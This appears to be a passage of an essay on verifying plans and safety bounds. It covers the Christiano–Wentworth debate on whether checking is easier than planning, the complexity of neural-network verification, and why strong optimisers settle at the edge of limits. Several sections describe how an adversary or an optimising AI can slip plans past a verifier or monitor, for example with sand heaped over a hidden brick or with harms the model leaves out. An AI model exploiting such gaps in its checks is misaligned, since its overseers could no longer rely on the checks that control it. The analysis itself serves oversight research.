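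Wentworth thought people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so their absence is weak evidence. Juries are notoriously unreliable, even though lawyers on each side point out the flaws in the other's case. Christiano said researchers could look for intermediate examples, such as flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm. In software, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can also prove it by carrying out the attack. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

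Another participant objected that confirming reported flaws one at a time never shows that none remain. This objection is serious for anyone who wants a bound, because a bound claims that no flaws remain. Christiano's argument supports using AI critics to catch bad plans, but a critic's failure to find flaws doesn't prove that a plan is safe.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later guessed that the disagreement comes down to whether checking is generally easy. If it is, people could safely delegate almost anything. The claim that checking is generally easy is stronger than the slogan, because checking a plan can be easier than making it and still be too hard to rely on.

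### What a conservative check does with unclear cases

A conservative check requires a taller pile than is strictly needed. Suppose a pile must be at least 6 inches tall and the ruler is never wrong by more than 0.2 inches. A verifier who requires a reading of at least 6.2 inches will never approve a pile under 6 inches, but may reject piles of almost 6.4 inches.

The same approach works for programs. A verifier can accept only programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves, all of which halt. It also refuses many programs that would halt. Turing's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows one that sometimes refuses to answer.

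Wentworth's adversary could submit a million piles under 6 inches, and a verifier using the ruler would refuse them all. But suppose the ruler's errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 inches. A 5.9-inch pile then gives a reading of 6.2 or more about once in 740 attempts, and an adversary who submits 1,000 such piles has a 74 per cent chance of getting one through. An adversary who knows that the verifier measures only height can pass every time by heaping sand over a hidden brick.

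Christiano's reply to Wentworth works for proofs if the check is sound, but Wentworth's objection is strong when a person judges plans by impression. A sound check never passes a plan that is unsafe in the verifier's model, so the adversary has to exploit a false assumption, a gap in the specification or a fault in the checker. The network verification competition showed that checkers do have such faults. A person who approves whatever looks good lacks the protection of a sound check, and each rejected plan gives the adversary another attempt.

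### Claims about every case

Let p be a plan and w everything the assumptions leave open, such as the weather or other people's actions. The plan is safe if

for every allowed w, the outcome of p under w is acceptable

A single bad w is enough to disprove this, but proving it takes an argument that covers every w, and the plan does not contain one.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether some allowed input makes a neural network produce a bad output is *NP-complete*, meaning the problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The evidence for a "yes" is a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Given that list, a computer can quickly find a matching bad input by linear programming.

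The verifier needs the opposite answer, that every allowed input is fine, and that question is *coNP-complete*. Ruling out the on-off patterns one by one is feasible only for the smallest networks. A good certificate can cover them all at once, as the function V did for the Lorenz system. But most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different classes. If so, no certificate format can give every safe network a certificate whose length grows only polynomially with the network's size. A verifier who insists on certificates that short would then have to refuse some safe networks, however hard their makers searched for one.

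Verification remains hard even when a network is shallow or narrow. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), it is coNP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that it stays hard with only four neurons in each layer. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that linear programming can verify a network without the step that replaces negative totals with zero, but such a network can represent only linear relationships.

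The number of steps affects the difficulty of checking more than width does. Bournez and colleagues consider a network that repeatedly processes its own output, much as a closed-loop controller keeps responding to the results of its last action. Deciding whether the system can reach a bad state is NP-complete if the number of steps is comparable to the size of the problem. It becomes NEXP-complete if the number of steps is written in binary, since 40 digits are then enough to specify a trillion steps. No method can solve every instance of a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time. This has been proven, whereas the same claim about NP-complete problems is still a conjecture.

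With no limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable, because a network four neurons wide can imitate any computer program. Wentworth's halting example therefore applies to controllers too. Undecidability only rules out a method that works for every system, so some systems can still be proved safe. Julian and Kochenderfer proved one of their collision-avoidance systems safe for all time, because the set of states it could reach stopped growing.

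Whether checking is harder than planning depends partly on what the planner has to achieve. A planner that must guarantee safety has to find a plan p that is acceptable for every w, so its task includes the verifier's. But a planner that only needs a good result in the likeliest case can ignore most values of w, and may be much faster than the verifier. If the plan can respond to events, the verifier has to show that for every disturbance there is a response that works for every later disturbance, and so on. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is based on this game, and the computation it requires grows quickly.

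A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that, for a fixed yes-or-no question, checking a proof need never be harder than answering the question, because the verifier can ignore the proof and work out the answer. So for a verifier with the planner's knowledge and computing power, checking is at worst as hard as planning. This limit doesn't apply to Wentworth's example, because writing one program that halts is a different problem from deciding whether any given program halts.

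### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Proving that a problem is NP-complete shows how hard it is relative to other problems, but doesn't establish how long it takes to solve. If P equals NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, then all the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems above have fast methods. Nobody knows whether P equals NP. The NP-completeness proofs are valid either way, but they are evidence of difficulty only if P and NP differ.

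Researchers who wanted more definite claims often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, solving 3-SAT, which Katz and colleagues encoded in a neural network, takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for n variables and some positive constant c. Together with such an encoding, the hypothesis implies that verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons for some networks.

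In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)), up to a constant in the exponent. That eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that claims based on the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. The algorithm also gives no new speedup for problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

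Network verification probably faces the same obstacle. Writing out a network's arithmetic in true-or-false variables takes many variables per neuron, whereas branch and bound needs at most one two-way split per neuron. Even 3-SAT gets no faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Earlier that month, Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's first large release of results brought nobody closer to settling P versus NP.

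### Three savings and where the cost goes

Verifiers in the eight cases saved work by solving a coarser problem than the planner did, using a certificate from the planner, or reusing one envelope for many plans.

Asking a coarser question can eliminate work without moving it elsewhere. For the Lorenz system, a few lines of algebra replaced days of supercomputing. The drawback comes later, when the looser bounds rule out more plans. For example, a self-driving car that keeps a gap of 83 m instead of 42 m nearly halves the capacity of its lane for as long as it is on the road.

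Whether a better bound is worth its cost depends on how often the old one restricts what can be done. A reactor operator that measures power more accurately can raise output by about 1.5 per cent. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running all year, that is about 131,000 extra megawatt-hours, worth $6.6 million at $50 each, which would pay for a lot of instruments and analysis. If a plan will be carried out only once, rejecting it may cost less than improving the bound.

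A certificate mostly shifts work from the verifier to the planner. Cook used factoring to show that checking can be easy, but factoring also shows how hard checking can be without a certificate. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and gives a verifier only the product, it is extremely hard to confirm that the product has exactly two prime factors. A verifier who is also given the primes can confirm it quickly. The planner already knows why the claim is true, so providing the reason takes almost no extra work.

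In other cases the planner has to search for the reason. *Hyperlyve* (2026) concerns neural networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, which must be zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. Such a network consists of flat pieces, and the lowest value on each piece is at a corner, so a verifier with a list of the corners only has to check the value at each one. Without the list, the problem is coNP-complete, and most of the method's computation goes into finding the pieces and their corners. A hostile planner could leave out a corner where the function is negative, so a full certificate would also have to show that the list is complete.

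Moving the work to the planner may increase the total, but the planner usually has the most to gain from approval, and the verifier doesn't need to trust the planner. AI-written proofs are making these certificates easier to produce, though the verifier will still refuse a safe plan if nobody can find a certificate for it.

Reusing an envelope spreads a large amount of initial work over many uses. The longest proof for the simplified collision-avoidance systems took 227 processor-hours, which is 0.8 seconds per encounter over a million encounters. But the proof applies only to those particular networks, so retraining them would require a new one. Auto GCAS needs no new analysis when the pilot changes, but achieving that took its developers nearly thirty years and required a smaller envelope.

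Designers can also restrict plans to a form that is easy to check. Many websites let visitors format text with Markdown, a very simple language, instead of web code, because it is hard to tell whether an arbitrary piece of web code is harmless. This saves the owners a great deal of checking, but it prevents visitors from doing most of what web code can do.

None of these savings reduces the work of building the model and writing the specification. In aviation, designers need a model of the aircraft anyway, so the verifier can use it with little extra work. A planner that has learned by trial and error may have no model that anybody can read. The verifier then has to build one from scratch, and checking could take more work than planning did.

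### Four causes of looseness

The bounds in the eight cases were loose for different reasons, and the remedy for one cause often does nothing for another.

| Cause | Examples | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost correlations | Boxes around a turning shape, reactor inputs all set to bad values, merged files | Track how quantities vary together | Computing time if the model contains the relation, new measurements if it doesn't |
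| Other people's choices | Drivers who may brake, pedestrians, bank customers | Agreed limits on behaviour, or physical separation | Enforcement, and a guarantee that fails when someone breaks the limit |
| Unobserved state | Ice on the road, a file that may be confidential, how trainees would have done without training | Better sensors, more context, or actions that are safe either way | Equipment, access to private information, less useful actions |
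| Unknown mechanisms | Metal fatigue, crumbling fuel, the effects of persuasion | Experiments, or a narrower specification | Years of research, or protection against fewer harms |

Mathematics alone can recover only some of the lost correlations. The equations for a turning square contain everything needed for a tight bound, but a monitor may have no information about how the risks of merged files are related. A simple test is to give the method more computing time, because the bound can tighten only if the model contains the missing information.

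A single bound can be loose for several reasons. The 83 m following distance assumes that the rear car may brake at only 4 m/s² while the car ahead may brake at 8. If better sensors and maintenance guaranteed 6 m/s² for the rear car, the distance would fall by 41 m. If a rule limited the car ahead to 6 m/s² instead, the distance would fall by only 19 m. The developer should therefore start with the car's own brakes and the road surface, which need nobody else's cooperation.

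If a monitor cannot observe the state that distinguishes a safe situation from a harmful one, it must either refuse safe actions or accept harmful ones, however well it is designed. Some states, such as how a trainee would have done without the course, can never be observed.

Unknown mechanisms are the most dangerous of the four because they need not make a bound look loose. If the verifier admits ignorance, the range of outcomes becomes very wide, as it does for the effects of a policy. But a bound may look tight and be false when nobody suspects the mechanism, as with the Comet's cabin, which seemed to have an unusually large margin.

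A very loose bound can still allow nearly optimal actions. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), an agent learned its own safety envelope from 196 samples, entering the forbidden region four times in the process. The learned envelope was 43 per cent too small, but the agent's actions differed from the optimal safe ones by only 2 per cent of the available range on average, and by 10 per cent at most. Presumably the controller rarely needed the missing part of the envelope.

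### Why strong optimisers end up at the edge

Other planners have good reason to use the whole envelope. The designers of the 777, A380 and 777X were trying to save weight, not to defeat the rule, and all three structures failed in tests within 4 per cent of the required load.

In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for systems that learn to earn a reward while keeping some expected harm, such as damage, within a limit. If every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the limit, the best permitted policy has an expected harm exactly equal to the limit.

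The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the limit is 8, a permitted policy has a cost of 6 and a reward of 10, and the best forbidden policy has a cost of 14 and a reward of 30. A system that picks the forbidden policy at random a quarter of the time has

expected cost = 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 14 = 8

expected reward = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15

The mixture stays within the limit and earns more than the first policy, so the first policy was not the best one permitted. The same step improves any policy that is strictly below the limit, as long as the forbidden policy earns more.

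Standard training methods often stop short of the limit, which happens to provide some protection. Fan and colleagues see the unused room as a missed opportunity, and their method moves the policy towards the limit from either side. On a simulated navigation task, it got more reward than the methods they compared it with and stayed closer to the limit. Better optimisers will therefore probably leave less room for error.

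When a plan is close to the limit, a small error is enough to cause a violation. If the verifier is as likely to underestimate a plan's cost as to overestimate it, about half of the plans estimated to be exactly at the limit will exceed it. If the errors are normally distributed and the estimates are two standard deviations below the limit, only about 2 per cent will. Searching many plans makes this worse, because plans whose cost the model underestimates look better than they are, so the search tends to pick them.

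Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied this effect in 90 standard linear programming problems. The best solution to such a problem normally lies at a corner, where several limits apply at once, so small errors in the data can make it break those limits. In 13 of the problems, errors of 0.01% in the less certain coefficients could make the solution exceed some limit by more than 50%. Solutions designed to tolerate such errors were almost as good as the originals.

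Optimisers also produce plans that are extreme in ways the limits don't cover. *De-risking solutions to optimization problems* (Bienstock and Sisson, 2026) describes a shipping problem with more than 10,000 possible combinations of route and time. The cheapest plan used about 150 of them, and the ten busiest carried roughly 40 per cent of the weight. A single blocked route could therefore do a lot of damage, but the model had no term for this risk. The paper's method looks for a plan that spreads the risk at little extra cost, or proves that none exists.

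Verifiers can protect against small errors by setting a stricter limit than the proven one. The optimiser may still choose plans right at the new limit, but errors smaller than the margin will do no harm. For example, a car that keeps a gap of 53 m instead of 42 m is safe even if the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. A margin does not protect against harms the model leaves out, because a plan can cause them while staying far inside every written limit. An AI that searches far more plans than its overseers can imagine is more likely to find such a plan, and will choose it if it scores well.
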